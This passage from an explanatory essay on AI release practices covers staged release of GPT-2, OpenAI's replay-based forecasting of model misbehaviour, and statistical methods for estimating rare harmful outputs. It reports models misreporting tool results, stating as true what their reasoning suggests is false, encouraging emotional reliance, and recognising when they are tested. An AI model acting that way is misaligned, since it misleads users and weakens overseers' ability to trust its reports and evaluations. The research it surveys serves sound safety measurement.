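3. People then have less bargaining power. A strike, for example, achieves little if the employer can manage without the strikers.
4. Losses in one area lead to losses in others. Companies with few workers may use their wealth to influence laws, and a government that collects little tax from wages has less reason to resist them.
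5. Eventually people may have too little influence left to reverse the change.

None of these steps requires an AI system to be hostile or disobey its user, so every model could pass its safety tests while the process continued.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind for assuming that technological progress will continue without interruption while people lose influence. People who lose their jobs can still vote, protest and demand limits on AI, and a society in serious trouble may be unable to keep building data centres. This objection is persuasive against the claim that disempowerment is inevitable, but less so if most people grow richer at each step and see no reason to object until they have lost the power to do so.

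Countries that live on oil revenue are a partial historical parallel. Many of their governments depend little on taxpayers and are not very accountable to them. But Norway had built strong institutions before it found oil, and it remained a democracy. If the parallel holds, the state of a country's institutions before AI replaces much of its workforce could matter a great deal.

Kulveit and colleagues call for more data collection. One obvious measure is workers' share of national income, but it changes slowly and for many reasons. In the United States it had already fallen by several percentage points between 2000 and ChatGPT's release. Researchers could get clearer evidence by comparing regions or public agencies that adopt AI at different times, as economists did with colleges that gained access to Facebook. Repeating Anthropic's study of Claude conversations would also show whether users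 are handing over more of their personal decisions.

These measures would show how much people rely on AI, but not whether they could stop. To find out, a tax office could process a random sample of cases without AI each year and record how many its staff complete correctly and on time. If the results got worse every year, the office would know it was losing the ability to work without AI, and it would still employ people who could train others.

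## Small releases, replayed conversations and extrapolation: getting evidence of use earlier

A tax office that tests its staff every year finds out how much it depends on AI only after adopting it. Developers would like this kind of evidence sooner, preferably before release. Merck got it before releasing a rotavirus vaccine by enlarging the trial to about 70,000 infants. AI developers have cheaper options, such as giving a model to a small group first, having an unreleased model answer messages that people sent to an older one, or using a small test to estimate the results of a much larger one.

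### Staged release

In a staged release, a developer gives a product to successively larger groups and checks for harm at each step. Suppose each group is ten times as large as the last. If none of the n people in one group is harmed, the rule of three puts the true rate below about 3/n, so the next group of 10n people should contain at most about 30 cases. Staging therefore limits how many people a hazard can injure before anyone notices it. A hazard that injures one user in a million would probably be noticed by the time ten million people had the product, after injuring about ten of them. If the developer had released the product to a billion people at once, the same hazard would have injured about 1,000.

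Releasing to a small group first works only for harms that appear quickly and are easy to recognise. A developer who started with 1,000 users and expanded tenfold every month would reach a billion users in six months, before a harm that takes a year to develop had appeared in anyone.

A small group is also a poor guide to hazards created by scale. If a company gives a new chatbot to a random 1% of its users, most of their friends, colleagues and competitors still won't have it. Releasing the chatbot to one whole town or college at a time, the way Facebook first opened to colleges, would be more informative. But a release in one town couldn't show what happens when most employers in a country screen applicants with the same model.

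The choice of early users also matters, since trusted partners are unlikely to use a model as criminals would. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) acknowledges that staged release may not reveal every use of a model, and suggests that a neutral board could decide who gets early access. Auditors could then publish unflattering results without fearing that the developer would end their access.

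### GPT-2's staged release in 2019

OpenAI tried staged release with GPT-2, an early language model that it feared people might use to produce spam and propaganda. In February 2019 it released a version with 124 million parameters. Three larger versions followed over the next nine months, the last with 1.5 billion.

According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the gaps between versions gave OpenAI time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. OpenAI also wanted to set a precedent. Its policy director, Jack Clark, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating its own.

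Each stage released a larger model for anyone to download, rather than giving the same model to more users. OpenAI couldn't take back a version once it was out, but it could hold back the next one if problems emerged. In August 2019 it said that misuse of the third version, or findings from its research partners, might change its plan to release the fourth.

OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2 in November and described what it had learned. Some of its partners had shown that extremists could train GPT-2 to write propaganda. Partners at Cornell University had asked people how credible they found the model's writing. The second-smallest version scored 6.07 out of 10, the next 6.72 and the largest 6.91. The small increase for the largest version made OpenAI more willing to release it. But a developer who compares each version only with the previous one can approve a series of small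 increases that add up to a large one.

OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" for GPT-2. This was weak evidence of safety, because OpenAI did not know how many people were using the downloaded copies or how much of any misuse it would hear about. It acknowledged that it could not be aware of all threats. It also thought that people would be more likely to misuse text generators once their output became more reliable and coherent, so even a clean record for GPT-2 would be weak evidence about the safety of later models.

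A delay also achieves less if other developers don't delay too. By November 2019, others had released larger language models. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes a worse failure with Stable Diffusion, an image generator. In 2022 its developer, Stability AI, let people use the model online before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days later. A staged release of a hosted model therefore also requires keeping the weights secure. If they stay secret, the developer can still withdraw a bad version, as OpenAI did within days of releasing the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

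### Replaying old conversations

A company that hosts a chatbot already has a large collection of realistic test questions, because its users write them every day. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method called Deployment Simulation that makes use of them:

1. OpenAI takes a sample of recent conversations with an existing model, removes identifying details, and cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
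2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI is not yet tracking.
4. AI graders count how often each known kind of misbehaviour occurs. This rate is the forecast.
5. After release, OpenAI runs the same graders on real conversations and compares the results with the forecast.

The last step lets OpenAI check whether its forecasts were right, which few pre-release tests allow. OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four versions of GPT-5, from August 2025 to March 2026, and tracked 20 behaviours. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a behaviour with a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. The largest errors can be roughly ten times as big.

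Williams, Sheahan and colleagues give detailed results for GPT-5.4 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They improved their method after the model's release, but finalised the forecasts before looking at the real rates. The table shows rates per 100,000 replies for five of the 20 behaviours.

| Behaviour | Previous model, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
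|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting as true what its reasoning suggests is false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast was right that GPT-5.4 would misreport the results of its tools about three times as often as GPT-5.2. But it also predicted that replies encouraging emotional reliance would become slightly less common, and they became two and a half times as common.

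The least accurate forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. The forecast was 21 times too low. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would do this as often as GPT-5.2 would have given a much closer estimate.

Across all 20 behaviours, the replay forecasts were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. For the 11 behaviours whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts were closer than that assumption in 8 cases. Developers most need to know about these larger changes, but they don't know beforehand which behaviours will change that much, so they can't use the forecasts only where they work best.

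Replay also did better than OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that have caused trouble before. Replay correctly predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 changes of at least that size in disallowed content, such as hateful or violent replies. The usual tests predicted 7 correctly.

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real conversations, which removed any error caused by people asking the new model different questions. The largest errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the simulation and the real product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI has since corrected one likely cause of the errors, a difference in how the simulation and the product generated replies.

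Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that replay can discover a new problem. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an audit of replayed conversations would have revealed it before release. It was the only significant new kind of misalignment they knew of in the ChatGPT conversations they studied. But they ran the audit in retrospect, and the behaviour was relatively common, so this one success doesn't show how many rarer problems an audit would miss.

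### Can the model tell that it is a replay?

Models have difficulty telling replayed conversations from real ones. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. It labelled nearly 100% of ordinary tests as tests, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions.

A second measurement counted how often GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested. It did so in 0.018% of real conversations, 0.007% of replayed ones and 26.8% of those in a set of tests for scheming. This count could miss cases where a model recognises a test without writing that down, and this concern is growing as models solve more problems without visible reasoning. Several of OpenAI's graders also rely on the model's reasoning to detect deception.

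Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because they act on files and websites that may have changed. An unreleased agent repeating its predecessor's work on live systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to prevent, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. OpenAI therefore has another AI model imitate the responses of the agent's tools. In a trial based on about 120,000 coding sessions by its employees, a third model tried to tell simulated sessions from real ones. At first it mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. Once the imitating model had access to the original session, the code and records of past responses, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

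OpenAI still uses the method. Its system card for GPT-6 Astra includes forecasts from replayed coding sessions, and *How we measure alignment* (OpenAI, 2026) lists deployment simulation among the company's current methods.

### What replay leaves out

Replay covers only the kinds of conversation the company collects. Williams and colleagues left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. A new model may also attract new uses. If people start asking it to manage their savings because it has become good at finance, last month's conversations will contain few such requests.

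OpenAI replays only one reply at a time, and says that early experiments with longer exchanges did not noticeably improve its forecasts. One reply may be enough to reveal a false statement about a tool, but it is less reassuring for the persecution cases in Anthropic's study of Claude, in which users' claims became more elaborate over 30 or more exchanges. The earlier replies in a replay come from the old model, so if that model did not encourage a delusion, the new one may never be tested on the conversation its own replies would have led to.

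Outsiders can't see a company's conversations. OpenAI repeated its forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but the forecasts were still accurate enough for an outside researcher to notice a large problem.

Very rare behaviour is the most basic limit. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure anything that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Such a failure may still happen many times a day. In mid-2025 people sent ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day, and about 700 million people used it each week, according to UNU's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, from the United Nations University. By November 2026 it had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology news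 site. If each person still sends as many messages, the daily total is now

2.5 billion × (1.2 ÷ 0.7) ≈ 4.3 billion

| True rate of a failure | Expected cases in a replay of 1 million messages | Expected cases a day among 4.3 billion messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 430,000 |
| 1 in 200,000 | 5 | 21,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 430 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.001 | 4 |

A failure that occurs once in 10 million messages would happen about 430 times a day, but a replay of a million messages would have only about a 10% chance of including it. How much those 430 cases matter depends on the failure. Wrong cooking times are a nuisance, but giving out usable instructions for a biological weapon even once could be catastrophic.

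### Extrapolating from near misses

A test that produces no failures may still reveal how close the model came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, used this information to forecast failures that their tests were too small to show.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a refusal 9,999 times and a dangerous answer once. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a query gets a bad answer its elicitation probability, p. They could estimate p by asking the question thousands of times, but to save time they mostly calculated the probability that the model would give one specific harmful answer.

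Their forecast then has four steps:

1. Measure p for each query in the test, and convert it into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
2. Rank the queries by score. In a test of 1,000 queries, about 1 in 1,000 of all similar queries should score at least as high as the top one, and about 1 in 100 at least as high as the tenth.
3. Fit a straight line through the ten highest scores: log S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries that score above ψ, and a and b are constants.
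4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected after release, n, by setting S = 1/n. This gives ψ = −(log n + b) ÷ a, which converts back into a probability for the riskiest query.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the highest flood in a thousand years from a shorter record. The theory describes the highest values in many kinds of data, but not all.

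An example with invented numbers shows how quickly the risk can grow. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the tenth-riskiest has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of producing a bad answer and the riskiest has a 1 in 10,000 chance. For simplicity, the line in this example runs exactly through both points.

| Number of queries | Chance of a bad answer to the riskiest query | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | Test |
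| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

A tester who asked each of the 1,000 questions once would almost certainly see no bad answers. But the forecast is that among 100,000 such questions, somebody will probably find one that produces a bad answer after about 60 attempts.

Small risks can also add up. If each of a million queries had a one-in-a-million chance of producing a bad answer, there would be a 63% chance of at least one bad answer. Jones and colleagues forecast this combined risk as well.

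To test the method, the researchers had an AI model write up to 100,000 queries asking for instructions to make each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They made forecasts from small samples and checked them against the rest. When they used 900 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest of 90,000 would be, they came within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all the sample sizes and models in their main misuse experiment, the figure was 72%.

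A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% could mean a true rate of 0.1% or 10%. More than a quarter of the forecasts in the main misuse experiment missed by even more. Still, a developer can use the forecast to judge whether a risk is likely to be negligible or serious, and can't do that from a count of zero failures. Forecasts for the riskiest query were too low 34% of the time, so they usually overstated the risk.

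### When the line bends

Jones and colleagues assume that queries after release are of the same kind as those in the test, only more numerous, though they note that attackers may adapt to a model and users may find new purposes for it. Their experiments also covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries. A day of ChatGPT messages is about four million times as many as 1,000 test queries.

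Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested eleven models on real user messages that WildChat's creators had marked as toxic, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for every model.

A rare kind of query can cause this. Suppose one message in 10,000 uses an unusual trick that works very well against the model. A test of 1,000 messages has a 90% chance of containing no such message, in which case the line describes only ordinary ones. A million messages after release would include about 100 with the trick. If the scores of ordinary messages contain no information about the trick, no statistical method can detect it from them, and the developer has to think of the trick or wait for someone to use it.

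Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecast. During training, they repeatedly use a small sample to forecast the riskiest inputs in a large set, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast error. In two artificial settings (a game where a model must protect a password, and a grid containing traps), the squared error fell by a factor of 14 to 60, and the largest risks also fell. It is too early to say whether this would also work against tricks missing from the training data.

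In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) try to make rare answers easier to observe by creating an unsafe version of a model and counting its harmful answers. To estimate the original's rate of harmful answers, they weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. If half the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and each is 5,000 times less likely under the original, the original's rate is 0.5 ÷ 5,000, or 1 in 10,000. This technique, called importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than repeatedly questioning the original model.

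Angell and colleagues also found that a single answer per request can understate the risk. When they put 313 harmful requests to an open model, Llama-3.1-8B, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them at the first attempt. After 10,000 attempts per request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74%. Rewording a request without changing its meaning could also change the risk. In one case, it raised the probability of a harmful answer from another model, Phi-4, from about one in a million to 19%. A test that uses only one wording may therefore miss even a common failure.

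Importance sampling of this kind requires access to a model's internal workings and an unsafe copy of the model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need the copy. It starts many answers with the original model, then puts more effort into the unfinished answers that seem most likely to become harmful. *PosteriorBench* (2026) evaluates methods for finding likely examples of a rare behaviour. A developer could study these examples before release.

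These methods reduce the work of measuring a behaviour that someone has already defined. Researchers still have to decide which behaviour to look for, and the estimates depend on which prompts they choose. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often 12 models would consume extreme amounts of computing resources, and the estimates varied substantially with both the model and the prompts.

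### The argument over learning by release

Since no test can include everything users will do, some people argue that developers should release products and learn from the mistakes. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made this case in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He criticised the demand for "trial without error", under which nobody may introduce a technology before showing that it will do no harm. He argued that such a rule prevents people from learning from small mistakes, and can keep a dangerous old product in use by blocking a safer new one.

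Wildavsky distinguished anticipation, preventing predicted dangers, from resilience, coping with dangers once they appear. He accepted anticipation for well-understood dangers. But a society that tries to prevent every imaginable danger will spend much of its money on dangers that never materialise and have less left for those that do. Collingridge took a similar view of error, and so preferred technologies whose mistakes people can correct.

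OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment. In 2023 it argued that releasing gradually more capable models would give people and institutions time to adapt, and that laboratory research could not predict every way people would use or abuse them. It also said it would change its plans if the balance between the benefits and risks of release shifted as models became more powerful, for example because they gave malicious users too much help.

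The GPT-4o update only partly supports this argument, because a few hundred test conversations would have revealed the flattery before release. Releasing a model to learn about a hazard is much easier to justify when the developer has seriously tried to find that hazard in other ways.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for resilience. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, leaving time to notice and correct problems. Because nobody can reliably estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, they favour measures that would help under many assumptions, such as incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and stronger defences against cyberattacks. They oppose restricting powerful models to a few organisations, partly because a failure at one of them could then do more damage.

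The cyberattacks of autumn 2026 somewhat support this view, since the attackers used known kinds of weakness that defenders could have fixed. But they also show a problem with relying on slow adoption. Hospitals and banks may take years to introduce a new technology, while criminals can start using it sooner because they don't need to train staff or satisfy a regulator.

Irreversible harm is a more fundamental objection. The political philosopher Robert Goodin argued, in a discussion of nuclear power, that trial and error is appropriate only if errors are likely to be small and people can quickly recognise and correct them. If, for illustration, each new model had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe from which society could not recover, the chance of at least one such catastrophe in 50 releases would be about 39%. Nobody would be able to apply the lesson afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor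 would object that nobody can supply a real figure. But the harm would be irreversible even without a reliable estimate of its probability, and published weights or a stolen model are hard to recall.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that governments may also wait too long for proof. They consider evidence irreplaceable, but argue that setting too high a standard for it leads regulators to systematically neglect certain risks. Defenders of tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s tried to delay regulation by calling for more evidence. Leaded petrol had followed the same pattern earlier, when a short study found no grounds for a ban and the industry then took over the research.

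Tobacco, fossil fuels and leaded petrol are all cases in which the warnings proved right, so they can't show how often a request for more evidence is reasonable. They do show that evidence may never be collected if the only people able to collect it would lose money by finding it. Casper and colleagues conclude that regulators should first make it easier to identify and study AI risks. They set out 15 goals for doing so, and find substantial room for improvement in Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the United States.

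Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to collect more evidence. The two sides disagree mainly about what developers may do before that evidence is available. Merck dealt with a smaller version of this problem by setting in advance the rules for stopping its rotavirus trial. An AI developer could likewise publish, before the first stage of a release, the rate of harmful replies that would stop it from moving to the next stage. That would make it harder for the developer to demand stronger evidence of harm once the model was earning money.
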